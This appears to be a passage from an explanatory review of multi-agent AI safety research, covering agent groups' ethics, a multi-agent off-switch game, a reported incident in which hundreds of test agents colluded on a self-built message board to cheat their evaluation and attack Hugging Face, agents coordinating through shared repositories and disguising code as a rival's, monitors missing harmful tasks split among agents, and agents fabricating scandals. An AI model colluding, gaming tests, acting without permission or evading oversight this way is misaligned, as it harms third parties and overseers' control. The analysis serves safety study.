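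The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, and false articles attracted more than true ones. The second had to keep costs as low as possible while deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

Organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents got better business results than a single agent but scored worse on ethics. This was partly because single agents more often refused to write a harmful proposal, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, the gap on their seven-point ethics scale shrank only from 2.92 to 2.27. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also gave the single agents higher ethics scores, 0.72 compared with 0.38 on a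 scale from 0 to 1.

The records suggest two causes. First, dividing the work left most agents with too narrow a view. An agent responsible for the whole proposal considered who might be harmed, but one that only projected revenue did not, and its task didn't include the ethical limits. Anderson recounts how a hacking group exploited this in 2025, using Claude for espionage by splitting the campaign into tasks that looked harmless separately.

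Second, agents that noticed a problem could not get the others to act on it. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. Among the programmers, one agent proposed a method that recommended as much misinformation as possible, and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent approved it, although it had written a more balanced method itself. Shen and colleagues think that a reviewer may even make matters worse, because each agent can leave the ethics to somebody else. They also varied the size, roles and connections of 90 consultancies, which made little difference.

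The model made much more difference. The table shows the organisations' scores minus the single agents' scores, both on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

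With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings. The business advantage disappeared too, which suggests that much of the organisations' success had come from proposals a single agent would not have made. In the news task, the single agent and the organisation both became more careful by the same amount with Opus 4.5, so the gap stayed the same. There was no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, though one scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent and the other had trouble sending emails in the right format.

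The result shows that a good score for a single agent may not carry over to a team, and that better training can fix this in one task but not in another. It does not show that groups behave worse than their members in general. Developers therefore have to test the team itself. Giving every agent the ethical limits along with its part of the job would be simple to try, although it would not stop other agents from ignoring one that objects.

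### When waiting for permission stops paying

A safe group should also let people stop it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that an agent could have a reason to allow this if it is unsure what people want. Suppose an action is equally likely to bring the agent's user a gain of 3 or a loss of 1. If the agent acts at once, the user gains 1 on average. If it first asks a person who knows which it will be, that person will approve only the gain, so the average rises to 1.5.

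The argument weakens if the person makes mistakes. Let μ be the benefit the agent expects from acting, σ the standard deviation of its uncertainty, and β a measure of how error-prone the person is. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that, if the agent's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, it is willing to wait as long as

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

If σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects more than 0.5 would rather act than risk a mistaken refusal, and one that expects less than −0.5 would rather drop the idea than risk a mistaken approval.

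Their main result is that two agents can each be willing to wait when alone but unwilling to wait when together. In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, cancel it, or wait for the manager to decide. The agents and the manager all want the company to make money, but each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's.

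When the other campaign is cancelled, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. The table shows what the agents expect when neither cancels, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both plan to wait, agent 1 can do slightly better by launching (0.41 instead of 0.39), because the manager might otherwise run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03), because the manager might otherwise leave campaign 1 running alone. Neither can then gain by going back to waiting, so both launch without permission, even though each would expect a better result if both waited.

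Agrawal and colleagues also show when this cannot happen. If the value of two actions is the sum of their separate values, the other agent's action adds the same amount to all of an agent's options and does not affect its choice. Agents that wait when alone will then wait together. But a small departure from this sum can be enough to make them act. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, and 0.15 more if the other agent acts too. The total of 0.55 is above the limit of 0.5, so the agent no longer waits once it expects the other to act.

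In a simpler, higher-stakes example from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for instructions, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3, but a country whose system waits while the other acts gets only 2. Each system therefore does best to wait if it expects the other to wait, and otherwise to act. A reliable promise to wait would solve this problem. In the advertising example, a promise from agent 2 would not be enough, because agent 1 gains by launching even if agent 2 waits.

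The theory assumes that agents choose at the same moment and cannot communicate, which is rarely true of a real team. The example also puts both agents close to the limit, so the differences are small, though Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the values. The failure also depends on the manager making mistakes, because an agent could never lose by waiting if the manager always chose the most profitable option. Finally, the agents must be able to launch without permission, so a company that lets only the manager launch doesn't have to rely on the agents' willingness to wait.

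### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together, although OpenAI had not asked them to and had tried to make it impossible. The company was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had set up themselves, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

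An unintended fault in the test made the tasks of many agents on the board impossible. The attack grew out of their attempts to pass anyway. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score them, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. By the definition above, this was closest to collusion, since the agents cooperated where people wanted them to work separately.

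The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". Anderson quotes one agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Some agents took on experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

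Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. This rate may not hold for other agents or other attacks. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Most of OpenAI's agents never took part. The board may have made the 533 behave worse, or it may have brought together the agents most likely to misbehave. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. There is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the attack.

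OpenAI suspects that the agents' training made them defer to one another. According to Anderson, the company believes that subagent training, which teaches a model to work under an orchestrator, played an important part. This is plausible because a model rewarded for carrying out another agent's assignments has little reason to learn which agents have the right to give them. It may then do work assigned by a stranger on a message board.

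But the agents also had ordinary reasons to cooperate, because many of them faced impossible tasks and a general way to cheat would have helped them all. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to put models with and without subagent training in the same situation. An especially informative test would be whether agents still obeyed their peers when they had nothing to gain.

Agents from another company have also coordinated without permission. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Anderson considers this case less serious and thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, which would give the two incidents the same likely cause. If not, the problem may be harder to fix, because models would be learning this behaviour from more general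 training.

Making agents less deferential would not always help. The three agents with contradictory orders fought because each held on to its own task, while the agents on the message board adopted the group's task too readily. Training agents to be more stubborn could prevent the second problem but worsen the first. Agents need to learn whose instructions count, and developers can support this with records that show which person or orchestrator gave each assignment. Anderson also recommends monitoring a group with a model from a different family than its members, because a copy might make the same misjudgement they do.

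### Do groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, for three reasons. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a group, an agent that picks up a more ambitious goal will try harder to spread it. And if developers keep breaking up such groups, the groups that survive will be those with the most persistent goals.

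The attack on Hugging Face supports parts of this. Agents seem to have looked for others mainly after they got stuck, as the first reason predicts. The group was also persistent. OpenAI once cleared the message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. But the group showed no sign of drifting towards larger ends. As Anderson acknowledges, its goal was still to do well on its hacking test.

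The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues are evidence against the second reason, at least for openly stated ideas. Harmful goals spread less well than benign ones, and many ideas became milder as agents repeated them in their own words. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the operating system the agents ran on, and a call for AI supremacy became an offer to write monitoring scripts. Some versions kept their content over ten meetings, but only after the researchers had selected them for it.

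A goal that an agent tries harder to spread can still gain fewer supporters if other agents usually reject it. Suppose an agent with a modest goal approaches four others and persuades half of them, while an agent with an ambitious goal approaches ten and persuades a tenth. The modest goal gains two supporters and the ambitious goal gains one. These numbers are invented, and Anderson notes that nobody knows the real ones. The real numbers may also change if future models accept ambitious goals more readily, or if an agent can hide what it is recruiting others for.

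A group can do serious harm without such drift. The agents on the message board began by asking each other for help with single tasks. Within three days they had moved to joint projects and then to attacking another company, while their aim stayed much the same. Their methods became more ambitious because hundreds of agents could attempt things that one could not. A developer who waits for signs of a larger goal may therefore notice the danger too late. Unauthorised communication between the agents began more than two days before the attack and would have been an earlier warning.

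## Harmful artefacts and who answers for them

Agents can follow their instructions, cooperate smoothly and still make something harmful. In 2023, Zhuge and colleagues demonstrated this with two chat agents, an "Intelligent Agent" and a gossip columnist. The first instruction was to find scandals involving John, a hypothetical politician. The answer described an invented bribery scheme and several invented accusations of sexual misconduct. A request for details produced equally fictitious luxury holidays, leaked emails and financial records. The last request was for a political analyst's opinion, and the answer included a made-up quotation from one.

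A single chatbot could have written the same story for a person who kept asking. In the group, the agents asked each other for the evidence and expert comment that made the story look like journalism, so no person had to.

### Many voices, one source

A group of agents can repeat a falsehood many times, make it seem that independent sources agree, and divide harmful work into parts that each look harmless. Apparent agreement is persuasive because people sensibly give more weight to a claim when several sources confirm it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that John took bribes, and that a news report saying he did is three times more likely to appear if it is true than if it is false. Four independent reports raise the chance to 45%. If all four come from one group of agents repeating one story, they should count as one report at most, which raises the chance only to 3%.

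Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that groups of AI agents could manufacture public consensus. They describe one operator running thousands of AI personas, each with a lasting identity and memory. The personas would join online communities, test which messages work and adapt to the replies. The co-authors include Baronchelli and Garcia, who studied how conventions form among language models.

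This is largely a forecast. The early signs that Schroeder and colleagues cite are simpler, such as deepfakes and fabricated news outlets around recent elections. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, had already found 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post text from ChatGPT. They identified the accounts because some had accidentally posted the chatbot's standard refusals. A more careful operator would have been much harder to catch, so known cases are a poor guide to how common such networks are.

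One operator could run 3,333 agents, which would make up a quarter of the total if they joined a community of 10,000 people as fake members. That might be enough to overturn a convention, because a committed minority of about 25% could do so in experiments where people agreed on names. But the threshold may not apply to elections, because people have many reasons to hold on to their political views, while participants in those experiments had no reason to care which name won.

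### Finding the faulty step

When a group of agents produces something false or defective, the record of its work may contain dozens of mistakes, most of them harmless. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Z(τ) is 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replacing agent i's action at step t with a correct one, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, gives a new run τ′. The original action is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. When several errors qualify, the researchers blame the earliest.

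That last rule is only a convention. Suppose a planner writes the wrong year in a brief, a researcher relies on it, and a reviewer approves the result. Any of the three could have prevented the mistake, but under this rule the planner is responsible. A newspaper that made the same mistake might instead blame the reviewer, whose job was to catch such errors.

A different problem arises when two agents make unrelated errors that are each enough to ruin the result. If the rest of the run stays the same, correcting only one error still leaves a ruined result. Neither error then counts as decisive, although both agents were at fault.

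Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels. The researchers then gave language models the same task in three ways. The model saw the whole record at once, saw it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error.

Reading the whole record worked best for identifying the agent, with an average score of 53.5%, because the model could compare all the agents' behaviour. Reading step by step worked best for finding the step with the error, but averaged only 14.2%. On the shorter records, without the correct answer to the task, it found the right step 15.3% of the time, less often than random guessing (19.1%).

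Later methods are considerably better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first works out which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then traces the failure backwards, looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, and selects up to four suspects. A language model then judges which correction would have saved the run. The table compares this method with random guessing, the original step-by-step method, and two methods other researchers developed in between, ECHO and CHIEF. The hand-built system has the longer records, up to 130 steps.

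| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| ECHO | 67.9% | 26.8% | 67.2% | 27.2% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Across both sets, the newest method finds the decisive step in about 82 of 184 runs, or 45%. That can save a developer hours of reading, but it is far too unreliable to be the basis for penalties. The method never reruns the task with the error corrected, so its final check is an untested judgement about what would have happened.

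Researchers can avoid that uncertainty by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures that its developers made by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is known, although *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer.

Inserted errors can also leave clues that real ones do not. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that a game-playing agent in one of this collection's systems stopped writing out its reasoning after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning located the error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these examples scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, without such training,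 scored 58.8% and lost about four points.

In another collection, where the task is to name all the agents at fault, Xu and Gao tried blaming every agent every time. This scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, nearly the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents at fault counted, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Giving partial credit can therefore make blaming everyone look nearly as accurate as trying to identify which agents were at fault.

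Finding the faulty agent does not identify the responsible person. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) examined 20 failures of a single financial research agent and concluded that the writer of its instructions was responsible for fixing 13 of them. In a group of agents, one company may supply the model, another the harness and a third the tools, while different people own the agents. Each can truthfully say that the failure also depended on someone else's contribution.

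### Who discovered the enzyme?

Credit is as hard to divide as blame. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) credited Claude with a biological discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for interesting relatives of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

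One of the 20 was a system in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this, but had shared unpublished work with Claude while using it for code and drafts. Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that the search relied more heavily on earlier knowledge and human direction than Anthropic suggested.

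Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists could not read those transcripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) also compares the company's accounts of the human role. The announcement limited that role to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report describes a search without human intervention, then a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited the discovery "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude.

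*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, lists six authors, all of them people at Anthropic, who chose this family of enzymes for the search. They cite the agents' transcripts as evidence that Claude noticed the repeats by examining the DNA directly, and link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

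The transcripts are good evidence of how the agents found the pattern in this search, but they can't show whether anyone had found it before. Dated drafts from Mestre's team could settle that. Finding out whether the team's work reached the model would require training records, or a repeat of the search with a model that finished training before the team shared anything. No public evidence has settled this so far.

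It is also unclear how much credit the finding deserves. Nobody knows what ART does, and Yoon and colleagues have not shown that its enzyme is active. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports one biologist's view that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out its function. If so, most of the credit should go to whoever works out what ART does.

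US law does not recognise AI agents as inventors or authors. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that only a human can be the inventor on a patent. A company that wants to patent a product of its agents therefore has to identify a person who conceived the invention, which becomes harder the more it says the agents did alone. Another federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. People can still own the copyright in what they add, for example by selecting and arranging material from agents.

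### Records of who did what

A complete record would show what each agent read, wrote and did, and which person or orchestrator assigned the work. The harness should keep this record, because agents can't always be trusted to keep it themselves. In Anthropic's translation experiment, some agents disguised their code as a rival's.

Such a record shows who wrote a line, but not how much the line mattered. One way to measure that is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It is the average improvement an agent brings when agents join the group one at a time, taken over every possible order. If two agents find the same decisive document, whichever joins first gets the credit. Each joins first in half the orders, so each has a value of one half.

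An exact calculation is expensive because it needs the result for every possible combination of agents. The sixteen agents that wrote the C compiler have 65,536 combinations, and a single run cost nearly $20,000. Researchers can estimate the values from a sample of combinations, but they would still be rerunning expensive projects just to divide the credit.

Large records are also expensive to review. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents. Records help only if someone can search them, and the best automatic methods still miss the decisive step more often than they find it.

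### Identities for agents

A record also needs to connect an agent to someone who can answer for it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed identifiers for individual running copies of a system, not just for the model they share. An identifier could link to information about the developer, the person using the agent and any past incidents. Someone harmed by one copy could then find its owner without investigating every other copy.

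An account does not reliably identify the agent using it. Anderson notes that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, copies of Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The account name alone would not have shown which agent was acting. Cryptographic signatures make impersonation harder, but an agent that obtains another's key can still sign as the other agent.

Identities could also reveal false agreement if they showed how many different people owned a set of accounts. On Moltbook, for example, there were far more agents than people behind them. But requiring everyone to reveal their name would endanger people with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents. A credential that proves someone is a distinct person without revealing who they are would reduce this danger, though people could still sell or lend theirs to a propagandist.

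### Marks on texts and images

Developers can also mark what agents make. One method attaches a signed history to a file, listing the tools that created and edited it. The history disappears if someone takes a screenshot or a website strips the attached data. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the work itself.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide one in text. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list. It then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but a detector that can recreate the lists counts the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and G of a text's T tokens are green, the detector calculates

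z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))

With half the vocabulary green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. If it has 130, z is 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score as high. But if another agent rewrites the text and the count falls to 115, z is 2.1. About 2% of unmarked texts would reach that, so anyone who accepted that score as proof would falsely accuse many human writers.

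In a society of agents, one agent often edits or summarises another's work. If the last agent's model does not watermark its output, little of any earlier watermark may survive. If it does, the result may carry a watermark even though a person wrote the original. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also leave the watermark out.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. People and companies must disclose any deepfakes they publish. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give providers of generators already on the market until December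 2, 2026 to add the marks.

These duties will mostly affect companies that intend to obey the law. A mark also doesn't show whether the content is true. A false story about John's bribes and an accurate weather report might both correctly carry the same label. This makes the editorial exception sensible, since it replaces the label with a person who is answerable for the text.

### Testing the whole group

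Developers should also test the group as a whole, but according to Anderson, they publish few such tests. As of August 2026, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, the documents published with new models included only one, the competition between vending-machine businesses. Anderson also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that read each agent's record separately can miss a harmful task that someone has divided among the agents.

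A monitor that reads all the records together has a better chance of detecting harm, but finding rare failures takes many tests. If a group causes no harm in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The limit is therefore about 3% after 100 clean runs and 1% after 300. Running that many tests is practical for a group of five agents that answer a question, but very expensive for hundreds that work for a week.

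Testers can also test only the groups they think of. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work separately, so a test of the intended arrangement would not have included their message board. Deployed agents from different companies may form groups that none of their developers has seen.

### Rules for an agent economy

Some researchers therefore want to govern the environment where agents interact. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that general intelligence might first appear in a network of limited agents with complementary skills. They propose that agents trade in controlled markets, partly or wholly sealed off from the human economy. These markets would have auditable records, reputation systems, human oversight and ways to stop dangerous activity before it spreads.

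Zhuge and colleagues had imagined something similar, with language models as police officers, prosecutors and defence counsel. They also wanted rules against conflicts of interest, since one agent might belong to several economies and spy on one for another. As with monitors, the judge in such a court should run on a different model from the defendant.

A market can make harm unprofitable by requiring a deposit from each agent's owner. Suppose a false report earns its author g, and the owner loses a deposit D if the market catches the agent, which happens with probability p. If a caught agent earns nothing, lying loses money on average when

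D > g(1 − p)/p

The deposit has to exceed $900 if the gain is $100 and the chance of being caught is 10%. If investigators then blame the wrong agent in three cases out of ten, the chance that the guilty one pays falls to 7% and the deposit needed rises to about $1,330. Honest owners would also sometimes lose their deposits. Better failure attribution would therefore make such a market cheaper to join and fairer.

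Market rules bind only the agents that take part in the market, and they work best when harm is easy to price. A buyer can estimate the cost of a bad translation, but the damage from a thousand fake citizens in an election is spread over everyone who trusted the debate, none of whom is party to the contract. An operator who wants political influence may also regard a lost deposit as a reasonable expense.

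### Who pays for the harm

Courts can avoid some of these difficulties by holding companies responsible without asking which agent erred. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, only that a defect caused the harm, and a court can presume part of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them, leaving the companies to dispute whose agent was at fault. The rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

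They cover death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not a ruined reputation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A real politician in John's position would therefore have to rely mainly on ordinary defamation law.

An American case shows how difficult that can be. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. A website that published the two agents' story about John as news would have a weaker defence, since its readers would have neither the warning nor the journalist's reasons for doubt.
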